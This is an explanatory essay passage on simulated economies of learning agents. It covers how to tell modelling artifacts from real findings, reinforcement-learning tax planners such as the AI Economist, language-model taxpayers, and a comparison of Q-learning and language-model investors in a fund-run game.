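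Market models of AI agents run on a much shorter timescale, so a map could be more useful for them. For example, Kohli's simulated market was stable in the baseline but could collapse when other investors withdrew more sharply in a crisis. A map with the advisers' market share on one axis and how sharply other investors withdraw on the other would show how close the baseline is to the border between stability and collapse.

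## When is a predicted failure only an artifact of the assumed rules?

A predicted failure is an artifact if it depends on an assumption the modeller made only to get the model running. Sensitivity analysis can show that a result depends on an assumption, but not whether the assumption is part of the mechanism under study. The modeller has to decide that, preferably before seeing the result.

### Errors and artifacts

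*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes artifacts from errors. An error is a mismatch between what the modeller thinks the program does and what it does. With an artifact, the program does what the modeller intended, but the modeller is wrong about which assumptions cause the result.

Core assumptions are the ones the modeller considers important for the model's purpose. The modeller adds accessory assumptions because the program cannot run without them. For example, a model of neighbours needs some kind of map. If the modeller believed that the shape of the map's cells made no difference, but a pattern appears with square cells and not with hexagonal ones, the pattern is an artifact.

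Both problems can occur in the evenly spaced stop-loss market, where a 1% shock should make all ten agents sell if each sale lowers the price by 1%. Suppose the program stores 1% as 0.01 and adds 0.01 to the loss after each sale. In the number format that most computers use, rounding makes the loss after the shock and nine sales 0.09999999999999999 instead of 0.1, so the tenth agent, whose limit is 10%, never sells. This is an error because the modeller intended exact arithmetic.

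With evenly spaced stop-loss limits and exact arithmetic, all ten agents are certain to sell. If the limits are random instead, a complete sell-off is possible but not certain. The certainty is therefore an artifact if the modeller attributes it to stop-loss rules in general, though the possibility of a complete sell-off does not depend on the even spacing.

### Every result follows from the rules

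A simulated crash can be informative even though it follows from the modeller's assumptions. Every simulation's result is "built in" in this sense, since the computer only works out what the program implies. This is why Axtell and Farmer call a run a "sufficiency theorem". Mathematical theorems also follow from their assumptions, and they are still informative because people cannot see all the consequences in advance. Schelling's rule, for example, produced neighbourhoods that were five-sixths alike, although it did not specify that outcome.

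Critics make a stronger objection when they identify a particular assumption and show that the failure disappears under an equally reasonable alternative. Even then, the failure is an artifact only if the assumption is incidental to what the model is meant to explain. For example, the crashes in Thurner and colleagues' market model disappear when funds cannot borrow, but they are not an artifact, because the model is about the effects of borrowing.

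Whether an assumption is core or accessory depends on the question. Kohli's AI advisers trade on the same day their plans change. That assumption is core in a study of fast automation, but accessory in a study of whether shared AI models are dangerous.

Artifacts often enter when a modeller turns an informal idea into a program. To simulate the idea that AI traders react alike, the modeller also has to choose how many assets they trade, who acts first and how they learn. The results on model diversity conflict partly because some of the simulated markets had one risky asset and Kohli's had 20.

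### Technical trading in the Santa Fe market

Technical trading means using patterns in past prices to predict future ones. Many traders believe it works, although standard theory implies it can be profitable only by luck. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) tried to explain this discrepancy with the Santa Fe artificial stock market.

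The market has 25 traders, who divide their money between one stock and a risk-free bond. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, and each rule combines a condition with a formula for predicting the next price and dividend. The condition specifies whether each of 12 statements about the market, such as "the price is above its average over the last 100 periods", must be true, must be false or can be either. Six statements compare the price with the dividend, and four concern price trends. The other two are controls, one always true and one always false.

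Traders use the rules that have recently forecast best. Occasionally, a genetic algorithm replaces a trader's worst rules with combinations or mutated (randomly altered) copies of better ones.

Arthur and colleagues ran the market for 250,000 periods with each of 25 seeds. When the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, prices stayed close to their rational-expectations value and traders stopped using the trend statements. When it ran every 250 periods, use of the trend statements rose and then levelled off, trading volume was about three times as high, and small bubbles and crashes appeared. The researchers concluded that technical trading emerges if traders explore new ideas quickly enough.

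Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found a flaw in the mutation step. When mutation altered an ignored statement, the rule began to use it with a probability of 2/3. When it altered a statement already in use, the statement stayed in use with a probability of only 1/3. If a share *P* of the statements is in use and mutation alters all of them, the new share is

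*P*/3 + 2(1 − *P*)/3 = (2 − *P*)/3

This equals *P* only when *P* is one half, so mutation raises any lower share. The program altered each statement with a probability of 3%. If a rule used 5% of the statements, one round of mutation would raise that share to 6.8% on average.

The designers had believed that mutation left the share unchanged. Other parts of the program, including a small penalty for complicated rules, kept the share far below one half. But faster learning meant more mutation, so traders who learned faster would use more statements even if the statements were useless. Comparing the two learning speeds therefore could not separate useful technical trading from the effect of mutation. Comparing the trend statements with the two controls is a better test, because mutation affects them all in the same way.

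Ehrentreich rebuilt the market with a mutation step designed to be neutral and a check that removed contradictory conditions. At every learning speed, traders eventually stopped using any of the statements. They could still learn. When Ehrentreich gave them a dividend that alternated regularly between two levels, they used some statements extensively and forecast much better than traders without access to them.

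The idea that learning speed changes the market partly survived. The table compares the rebuilt market with published results for the original.

| Periods between learning rounds | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, rebuilt | Runs with volatility clustering, original | Runs with volatility clustering, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 44% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 100% | 40% |
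| 20 | – | 0.05 | – | 48% |
| 1 | – | 9.05 | – | 100% |

The rebuilt market still became turbulent, but only when traders learned far more often.

Joshi, Parker and Bedau had already built on the original finding in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*. They used the Santa Fe market to argue that technical trading benefits each trader whatever the others do, but leaves all of them worse off if everyone does it. In the rebuilt market, technical traders had only a slight advantage, and only in the early periods. Ehrentreich concluded that the argument does not hold in the long run.

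In the corrected version, the chance that mutation brings a statement into use depends on how many statements the trader already uses, so once that number reaches zero, mutation can never raise it. Ehrentreich knew this and chose not to set a minimum, to show how strongly traders were drawn to zero. But the number could also reach zero partly by chance, so the complete disappearance of technical trading may be partly an artifact too. Ehrentreich's later book, *The Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model Revisited*, finds that when selection is weak, evolution does not guarantee that only the best trading rules survive, which leaves some room for technical trading.

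Galán and colleagues count the biased mutation as an error because the program did not meet its designers' own requirement. They add that it does not refute some of the model's most important conclusions. But for anyone who wants to know whether real traders would take up technical trading, the error has the same effect as an artifact, because a programming detail with no counterpart in a real market helped produce the headline result.

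### Random traders and efficient markets

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in market experiments with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction, as in Axtell and Farmer's simulated market, was that nobody could trade at a loss. Allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, came close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' intelligence.

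The result seemed to imply that market structure also brings prices to their equilibrium level, but Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that this depends on the shape of supply and demand. When the two are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium, and the size of the gap can be predicted from probabilities alone.

A simplified market shows how this can happen. Ten buyers each value a good at $150, and 20 sellers each have a cost of $50. With more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to $50. Suppose a computer repeatedly pairs a random buyer with a random seller. The buyer bids a random amount from $0 to $150, the seller asks for a random amount from $50 to $200, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The average price is $100, twice the equilibrium price, because these traders do not respond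 to the surplus of sellers. All ten buyers still eventually get the good, so efficiency is 100%.

Cliff and Bruten's finding therefore limits what the experiment shows about prices but does not refute its efficiency result. Efficiency depends more on another accessory assumption, resampling, which let Gode and Sunder's traders make new random bids if earlier ones failed. In the simplified market, a single pair of bids leads to a trade 22% of the time. If the same buyer and seller can try ten times, the chance rises to 92%.

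*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the resampling assumption from Gode and Sunder's model, which had let traders try again and again. Keeping traders from making losses was then no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning made the market slightly less efficient with resampling but much more efficient without it, so the claim that intelligence hardly matters depended on this assumption. The finding about market structure did not, since the continuous double auction was more efficient than the other one-at-a-time trading systems in the study with or without resampling.

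### Ten versions of an AI economy

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) simulates how income might shift from people to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human work. The simulations use equations for total output and income rather than modelling the decisions of separate firms and workers, so they are not agent-based. But Stiefenhofer runs them with ten production functions, the formulas that determine how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Comparing the results shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of production function.

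In Stiefenhofer's summary, AI can replace human workers under four of the functions if certain conditions hold. It cannot under four others, although for one of those this is true only if production needs human knowledge. The remaining two do not determine whether it can.

The reason is easier to see with only two inputs. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of human labour *L* and AI labour *M*, and pays each input according to what an extra unit of it adds to output. AI labour then grows to ten units.

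| Production function | Output | Human share of income at first | Human share after AI labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *L* + *M* | 50% | 9% |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | (*L*^0.9 + *M*^0.9)^(1/0.9) | 50% | 11% |
| Cobb–Douglas | √(*LM*) | 50% | 50% |
| Leontief | The smaller of *L* and *M* | Undetermined | 100% |

The assumed production function largely determines what share of income people receive. In the linear economy, AI can do the same work as people, so people's share shrinks as AI labour grows. People receive all the income in the Leontief economy, because every unit of AI labour must be paired with human labour and any extra AI is idle.

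Stiefenhofer's Cobb–Douglas simulation also depends on an assumed trend. Output is proportional to

*L*^α · *M*^β · *K*^γ · *J*^δ

where *K* is human-owned capital and *J* is AI-owned capital. The share of income that goes to AI is (β + δ)/(α + β + γ + δ), whatever the amounts of labour and capital. Stiefenhofer sets α to 0.55 and γ to 0.4, and raises β from 0.3 to 0.85 and δ from 0.35 to 0.75 over time. AI's share therefore has to rise from 41% to 63%. If β and δ stayed at their starting values, it would remain at 41% even if the economy added a million times more AI labour.

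Even so, the results are not artifacts in Galán and colleagues' sense, because how easily AI can replace people is the central question, and Stiefenhofer varies that assumption and says that the outcome depends on it. If the paper had used only the linear function, readers could have mistaken its results for a forecast of human redundancy. The comparison shows that economists need to measure how easily AI can substitute for people in different kinds of work, because the simulations cannot tell them.

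### A test for artifacts

These cases suggest five checks for a predicted collective failure. Several of them appear in a longer list of recommendations by Galán and colleagues.

**1. Replacing each accessory assumption.** The modeller lists the core assumptions in advance and keeps them fixed while trying reasonable alternatives for the rest, such as a different network, learning method or number of assets. Only conclusions that hold in every version apply to the general idea behind the model. Learning methods need particular attention, since researchers dispute whether some pricing algorithms collude only because of how they learn. With language-model agents, the wording of the prompt is often an accessory assumption too.

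**2. Changing the order and timing of moves.** In the original stop-loss market, the order of sales makes no difference, because each sale can only bring the other agents closer to selling. The order does matter if the market also includes a bargain hunter who buys once, when the loss reaches 3%, and raises the price by 1% of its original level. After a 1% shock, the first two agents sell and the loss reaches 3%. The third agent now wants to sell, and the bargain hunter wants to buy.

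| Who moves first when both want to trade | Final loss |
|---|---|
| The bargain hunter | 2% |
| The seller | 10% |
| Chosen at random each time | Between 2% and 10% |

With a random order, all ten agents sell in only one run out of 256. If the program always processes sellers first, all ten sell in every run. If that order represents something real, such as some agents having faster computers, it belongs in the model as a core assumption and needs evidence.

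**3. A second team should rebuild the model independently**, working from the written description rather than the original code, and ideally using another programming language and random-number generator. The team should also analyse parts of the model mathematically. One line of algebra is enough to find the flaw in the Santa Fe market, although its effect had looked like a discovery after 250,000 simulated periods.

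**4. The outcome may be built into the rules.** One way to check is to switch off the supposed cause and see whether the result remains. In Stiefenhofer's Cobb–Douglas economy, AI's share of income rises even if the amount of AI never changes, so growth in the amount of AI cannot be the cause. The apparent success of a remedy needs the same scrutiny. One of Stiefenhofer's tax policies deducts a fixed amount from AI's output in every period, which makes a reduction in AI's economic power almost inevitable.

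**5. A predicted failure may disappear if agents can respond to it.** In the stop-loss market, a 1% shock lowers a price of $100 to $89. If the shock alone justified a price of $99, anyone who bought at $89 could earn about 11% when the price recovered. Leaving such buyers out of the model means assuming that nobody notices the opportunity.

One way to run this check is to let one agent learn while the other agents' rules stay fixed. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find strategies that earned more than simple random trading rules. The modeller can then give the better strategy to more agents and see whether the failure still happens. Finding a more profitable strategy doesn't alone show that the original prediction was wrong, because the market might fail in the same way if everyone adopted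 it.

Responses can also make a failure worse. If the stop-loss agents expected a cascade, each might try to sell before the others. If all ten lowered their limits to 0.5%, a 0.5% shock would make them all sell, although previously it would have caused no sales.

A predicted failure may be realistic even if it disappears when the model's agents can respond, because real agents may lack the time, money or legal freedom to do so. The pound's flash crash in 2016 was too fast for most people to reconsider their strategies, and a fund facing a margin call has little choice. Fixed rules may be realistic for such short episodes, but they are much harder to defend in a model that runs for years.

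## What can economies of learning agents say about tax and policy?

Economies of learning agents can expose loopholes in a tax and side effects that a standard formula leaves out. The tax rates they produce are much less reliable, because the rates depend on what the modeller assumes people want and can do. These models use reinforcement learning to train the taxpayers, and often the government too, so behaviour can change when the policy does. This partly answers Lucas's objection to models in which people's behavioural rules stay the same after a policy change.

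The founding work is the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020) and revised the model and results in the final version (2022), also titled *The AI Economist*.

### The formula to beat

Taxing high incomes and sharing out the revenue makes a society more equal, but it also gives people less reason to work. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best compromise. It gives the marginal tax rate, the tax on one extra unit of income, for people who earn *z*:

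τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) · *e*(*z*))

- *G* is the value society places on extra money for people who earn more than *z*. It is 0 if their gains don't count at all, and 1 if they count as much as the average person's.
- *a* is high if many people earn about *z* and few earn more. A higher rate at *z* then discourages many people but collects money from few.
- *e* is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra unit rises by 1%.

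If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 62% with an elasticity of 0.25 and 29% with an elasticity of 1. *G* and *a* come from the distribution of incomes and a judgement about fairness, but economists have to estimate the elasticity, and this is difficult. The formula also assumes a single period in which nobody's work affects anyone else's income.

### A world of wood, stone and houses

The AI Economist's main economy drops both assumptions. Four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them in an auction, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

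Each agent tries to maximise its utility,

(*C*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is the number of coins it has and *L* is all the labour it has done. The parameter η determines how quickly extra coins lose value. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *The AI Economist*, set it to 0.23, so an extra coin adds 0.35 to utility for an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 for one with 1,000. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour. If the richer agent earns 15 coins from a house, its utility rises by about 3.1, so building is worthwhile. A 50% tax would reduce this gain to about 1.5, and the agent would do better to stop.

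The government is a single learning agent, the planner, which observes incomes and trades but not skills. At the start of each year, it sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The brackets come from the 2018 US tax schedule, with one coin for every $1,000. Each rate can be from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows 1.8 billion schedules. The simulation collects the tax at the end of the year and divides it equally among the agents.

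In the headline experiments, the planner maximises equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. For *N* agents, equality is

1 − [*N* / (*N* − 1)] · Gini, with Gini = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*Cᵢ* − *Cⱼ*| / (2*N* Σ*ᵢ* *Cᵢ*)

It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. Three invented outcomes show how the measure works:

| Coins of the four agents | Total | Equality | Score |
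|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 1,400 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 667 |
| 250, 350, 400, 800 | 1,800 | 0.69 | 1,233 |
| 300, 300, 300, 300 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |

By this measure, doubling equality is well worth losing a tenth of total output, but moving from there to complete equality is not worth losing another third.

### Training taxpayers and government together

Two-level reinforcement learning trains the agents and the planner at the same time:

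1. The planner's neural network sets the year's tax rates.
2. The agents act for 100 steps. Each agent's reward is the change in its own utility.
3. The simulation collects and redistributes the tax. The planner's reward is the change in its own objective.
4. At regular intervals, the learning algorithm adjusts both networks to make the actions that brought more reward more likely.

The agents share one network but behave differently because each sees its own skill, location and possessions.

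Training the planner and the agents together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. At first the planner sets tax rates at random, and many are high. The agents haven't yet learned to earn much, so the effort of working outweighs their after-tax income, and they may learn not to work. If nobody works, no tax schedule raises any revenue, and the planner can't learn which schedules are better.

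The researchers solved this by making the problem harder in stages. The agents first learned without taxes, while the penalty for working rose gradually to its full level. The researchers then introduced taxes and gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%. They also gave the planner a bonus for choosing rates more randomly, a technique called entropy regularisation. The bonus is proportional to −Σ π log π, where π is the probability of picking each possible rate. This sum is about 3 if all 21 rates are equally likely and 0 if the planner always picks the same one.

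A large bonus kept the taxes random at first, so the agents learned to respond to many different schedules. The researchers then reduced the bonus to let the planner optimise, but the planner failed to improve if they reduced it too quickly. Training took a billion steps, and the planner's results still swung widely early on.

### Did the planner beat the formula?

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on an economy that meets Saez's assumptions, where economists already know the right tax rates from his formula. In this economy, 100 agents each choose once how much to work, and the assumed disutility of work implies an elasticity of 0.4 for everyone. The planner's tax rates closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

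In the world of wood and stone, the planner did better than the formula. The researchers also tried a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to the poor.

| Version | Agents | Objective | Planner's gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2022 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
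| 2022 | 4 | Weighted utility | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | Weighted utility | 2% |

The 16% in the first row is the best-known figure, but it came from a comparison with a weaker version of the formula. In 2020 the researchers estimated the elasticity from the agents' recent incomes. For the later version they tried many values and kept the one that gave the formula its best result. With four agents this was about 3, whereas a standard regression gave 0.87. In the example above, where *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the best tax rate from 31% to 12%. The researchers also changed the model and the training between versions, so the stronger version of the formula may not explain all of the best-known figure's drop from 16% to 12%.

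Weighted utility is a fairer basis for comparison, because Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. On this measure, the advantage with ten agents is only about 2%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the formula's weakness to trade between agents. The most skilled agent specialises in building and buys wood and stone from the others. A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applies only to this builder, who responds by building less and buying less material. Prices fall, and the poorest agents lose income although their own tax rate has not changed. The formula ignores this effect, which could also occur in a real economy.

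### How the agents gamed the tax

The agents learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This reduces their tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 100 coins an agent earns each year and 20% of the rest. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 120 coins in total, while one that earns all 300 in a single year pays 90. If the two rates were swapped, earning everything in one year would instead raise the total from 90 coins to 120.

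| Income in each year | Tax if the rate falls with income | Tax if the rate rises with income |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 120 | 90 |
| 0 and 300 | 90 | 120 |

The agents played this game under Saez's rates, which mostly fell as income rose, and under the planner's, which fell over part of the income range. They did not play it under the US schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule still raised the most revenue.

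This result is useful because the loophole follows from simple arithmetic, and a government could check for it before passing a law. It doesn't show how often people would exploit the loophole, because the simulated agents have no food or rent to pay for and so can go a year without income. AI agents that run a business might also be able to go without income, so the warning may be more realistic for an economy of AI agents than for human workers.

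### What the tax rates depend on

**The number of agents** affects how much a tax takes from each one. With four agents, each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so an 80% rate takes only 60 coins out of every extra 100 earned. With ten agents it takes 72, and in a country of millions it would take almost 80. The small number of agents may help explain why the learned rates are so high. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's creators, that the original study's rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for low earners. They doubt voters would accept such rates.

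The agents' utility functions and skills are assumptions too. The researchers chose the agents' skills and how much they dislike working partly so that simulated incomes would roughly match US incomes in 2018. But many combinations of skill and willingness to work could produce the same incomes, and they could imply very different responses to a tax.

The agents can respond to taxes only through the actions the simulation allows, so they cannot hide income, move abroad or learn new skills. If real taxpayers can, a planner trained in this simulation will probably overestimate how much revenue high tax rates raise. On a map divided by water, the learned rates also depended on which agents could reach the wood.

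Training might stop at a poor solution. When runs shared a map and objective but used different seeds, their tax rates typically differed by about 6 percentage points in each bracket, compared with about 22 points between different settings. This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the agents found their best responses, because every run used the same learning method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on inferior behaviour without any sign that something is wrong. Rawat tested several methods on a simple economy with one household and a known solution, which is an easier problem than an economy where everyone learns at once. The algorithm used in the AI Economist scored 45.82, compared with 45.86 for the standard method, while another learning algorithm scored 45.17 and took much longer.

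**The objective** can change which tax policy ranks higher. Saez's rates always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity. A simulation can't determine which of these measures a society should prefer.

In 2020 the researchers wrote that they did not endorse the learned tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2022 they wrote that their conclusions were "not meant to be applied in the real world."

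### A pandemic fitted to real data

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the same training method to Covid-19 in the United States. The agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and each sets the strictness of its restrictions on a ten-point scale. The planner is the federal government, which can pay each person up to $55 a day. Stricter restrictions slow infections but raise unemployment, and federal payments make the economic loss easier for a state to bear.

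Every government maximises

α · (health index) + (1 − α) · (economic index)

The health index depends on deaths and the economic index on output. For each government, the researchers chose the α that made its actual policy look as good as possible.

The simulation's links between restrictions, infections and unemployment were fitted to data up to November 2020, and data from December were used to check the fit. When the simulation was run with the restrictions that states actually imposed, its predicted deaths and unemployment stayed close to the true figures until April 2021. This was an out-of-sample test, which the tax model never had. However, it tested the simulation's predictions only under the policies that governments chose, not under those the algorithm selected.

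The learned policies were stricter than the real ones at the start and relaxed sooner. In the simulation, they led to far fewer deaths, somewhat higher average unemployment and 4.7% higher federal welfare. Of the 51 state-level governments, 33 did better. The comparison favours the algorithm because it trained on the same simulated pandemic many times, while the real governments had one attempt and knew little about the virus. The learned policies also relaxed restrictions partly based on how many days had passed, which might not work in the next pandemic.

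The learned payments were highly sensitive to the objective. The learned federal policy paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. Quadrupling the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal objective raised the payments to $4.4 trillion.

The 4.7% gain was more robust to errors in the model. The researchers varied how strongly restrictions affected infections and unemployment. The learned policies kept their advantage in most combinations, but not when both effects were far from the fitted values. These tests did not change the model's structure, which has a single variant of the virus and vaccines that protect completely.

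### Larger economies

Later environments have more agents and look more like the models economists already use. In TaxAI, households with different and uncertain earnings decide how much to work and save but cannot borrow. The government learns to set taxes on income, wealth and consumption. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) describes TaxAI as extending the AI Economist's approach to large, varied populations. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income, which the government learns to set together with the taxes, so researchers can compare the same economy with and without it.

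Rawat reports that a 2025 study by Mi and colleagues increased the number of households in TaxAI from 100 to 1,000. In their method, each household responds to the distribution of all the others, so the model doesn't have to track every pair. The learned policy produced four times as much output per person as Saez's formula, and 19 times as much as the US income tax of 2022. No plausible tax reform would make Americans 19 times richer, so these figures reflect the simulated economy more than the tax. They also show that adding households does not by itself make a model realistic.

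A more cautious way to build such models is to start from an economy with a known solution. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), households learn how much to work and what share of their money to spend. With enough households, their behaviour matches the equilibrium of an established macroeconomic model. As with the one-step tax economy, this supports the learning method but does not show whether real households behave that way.

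Learning can also be used to describe how imperfect people behave instead of to find the best behaviour. Rawat describes a 2025 model by Kaplowitz in which a household doesn't know how likely it is to lose its job and learns from experience. The model reproduces a pattern in real spending, in which unemployed households that used to have few assets spend about half of a stimulus payment and those that used to have more spend about a third. This kind of evidence is more useful for predicting how a policy will affect people than a high score in a simulated economy.

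### Taxpayers with opinions

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained networks with language models. It simulates 100 workers whose skills follow US census data. Each worker is a small language model with a written biography, and another language model proposes tax rates. The models' weights stay fixed during the simulation, so they learn only from past results that the program adds to their prompts.

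The language-model planner raised welfare by 93% compared with the US tax schedule, while a schedule that the researchers labelled Saez raised it by 114%. They found the Saez schedule by making small changes to the planner's own rates and keeping the best result, which gave it an advantage. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the planner's taxes as better than Saez's. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports that a language-model planner outperformed the Saez formula in its own simulation. Such claims are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers set up the formula.

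The prompts contain some of the most important assumptions. One entrepreneur's biography includes the opinion that higher taxes feel like a punishment for success. Workers dissatisfied with their taxes lose a fixed amount of utility, equal to half their utility in the case the researchers used to set the penalty. Part of the 93% gain probably comes from removing this penalty rather than from higher or more equal incomes. Welfare also fell from 85% to 63% of the best level when the planner's prompt no longer included the sentence telling it to stick with tax rates that had worked well.

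Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In one society of three workers, two kept voting for each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. In theory, majorities can exploit minorities this way, but a group of three gives little evidence of how often they would.

### Have any been tested against a real policy change?

None of these studies reports a test against a real tax reform. The closest evidence comes from games with human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited about 100 Americans online in 2020 and paid them according to their results in a simplified version of the house-building game. One of the learned tax schedules did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. The learned schedule did significantly better on utility weighted towards the poor.

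Unlike the trained agents, the people often blocked one another's access to wood and stone. The researchers had also removed trading, the main reason the formula had failed among the AI agents, because they couldn't make it easy enough for people to use.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a different experiment that started with human behaviour. Players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to pay into a common fund, and a planner decided how to divide the proceeds. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate real players, trained the planner on these imitations, and tested it on new people. It learned to reward players for the share of their money they contributed, and to give little to those who contributed less than about half. This policy won more votes than the alternatives the researchers designed. Learned policies can therefore work on real people, at least in a small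 game with the same rules as the simulation.

Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that the field is still "largely at a proof-of-concept stage." To move past this stage, researchers could fit a model to data from before a tax reform, publish its forecast of incomes and revenue, and compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than a simple estimate based on the elasticity from earlier reforms.

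## Does the result survive a change of decision engine?

Researchers have found that changing the decision engine can remove a predicted failure, replace it with a different one or make no difference. Any test for artifacts should therefore vary the engine along with the model's other assumptions. The AI Economist trained all its agents by reinforcement learning, so it could not show how much of its outcome came from that method.

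### One fund, two kinds of investor

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, offers the clearest comparison. It gave the same game, about a run on an investment fund, to Q-learning investors and to language models.

Fifty investors each own one share in a fund, and 20 of them never sell. The other 30 choose at the same moment whether to redeem (hand back the share for cash) or stay until the fund's investments mature. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that much cash quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, staying pays

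2θ · (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how healthy the fund's investments are.

If nobody else redeems, staying is better whenever θ is above 0.5. If 20 others redeem, the fund has assets of 25 left for 30 shares, and θ has to be above 0.6. If all 29 others redeem, θ has to be above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). Between 0.5 and 0.76, theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone redeeming, because each investor does best by doing what the others do. A mass redemption in this range is a panic that leaves all the investors worse off than if they had stayed.

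Theory gives a single answer if each investor sees only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Investors should then redeem when their estimate is below a threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers.

| Version of the game | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investor, no others to worry about | Switch to staying at 0.5 | Switch at about 0.5 | Switch at about 0.5 |
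| 30 investors who know θ | Either outcome between 0.5 and 0.76 | All switch together at 0.56 | Some redeem and some stay |
| Same, with a risk of default | No change | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Private estimates of θ | Switch around 0.57 | Redeem too often if estimates are poor | Close to theory |

In the version with default risk, the fund pays its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff from staying is unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners kept redeeming even when staying had the higher average payoff regardless of what the others did.

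### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute these redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone is staying. Staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.6, while redeeming always pays 1. Each round is a separate game, so the Q-learning rule needs no term for future rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. An investor starts with the correct estimate of 1.6 for staying, and the fund then defaults five times in a row.

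| Defaults in a row | Estimated value of staying | Value of redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1 |

The investor now redeems, although staying is still worth 1.6 on average. Training lasted 500,000 rounds, and the first streak of five defaults takes only about 3,900 rounds on average to occur.

A single good round would lift the estimate back to 1.05 and correct the mistake. But an investor who redeems learns nothing more about staying unless it tries staying at random, and random choices fell from every round to fewer than one in 100 as training went on. Redemptions by the other 29 investors also reduce the payoff from staying. If all of them redeem, staying pays only 1.31 in a good round, or 1.05 on average, and one default is then enough to push a correct estimate below 1.

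The effect depends heavily on how the investors learn. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same fall would take 47 defaults in a row. When Anand and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the run came later, and the slowest learners hardly redeemed during training. The researchers argue that slow learning only postpones the run, but the delay could be longer than the life of any real fund. The size of the loss also matters. When investors got back 0.75 in a default, with the average payoff unchanged, they stopped redeeming at a θ about 20 percentage points lower, below the level at which staying is always better.

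Agents in the model also lack information that real investors would have. Someone who has left a fund can usually look up its later performance and learn what staying would have paid. A Q-learner that used such records would keep correcting its estimate, and the hot stove effect would largely disappear. The predicted run is therefore a risk with algorithms that learn only from their own payoffs and stop experimenting, and it may not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

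### Why identical language models disagreed

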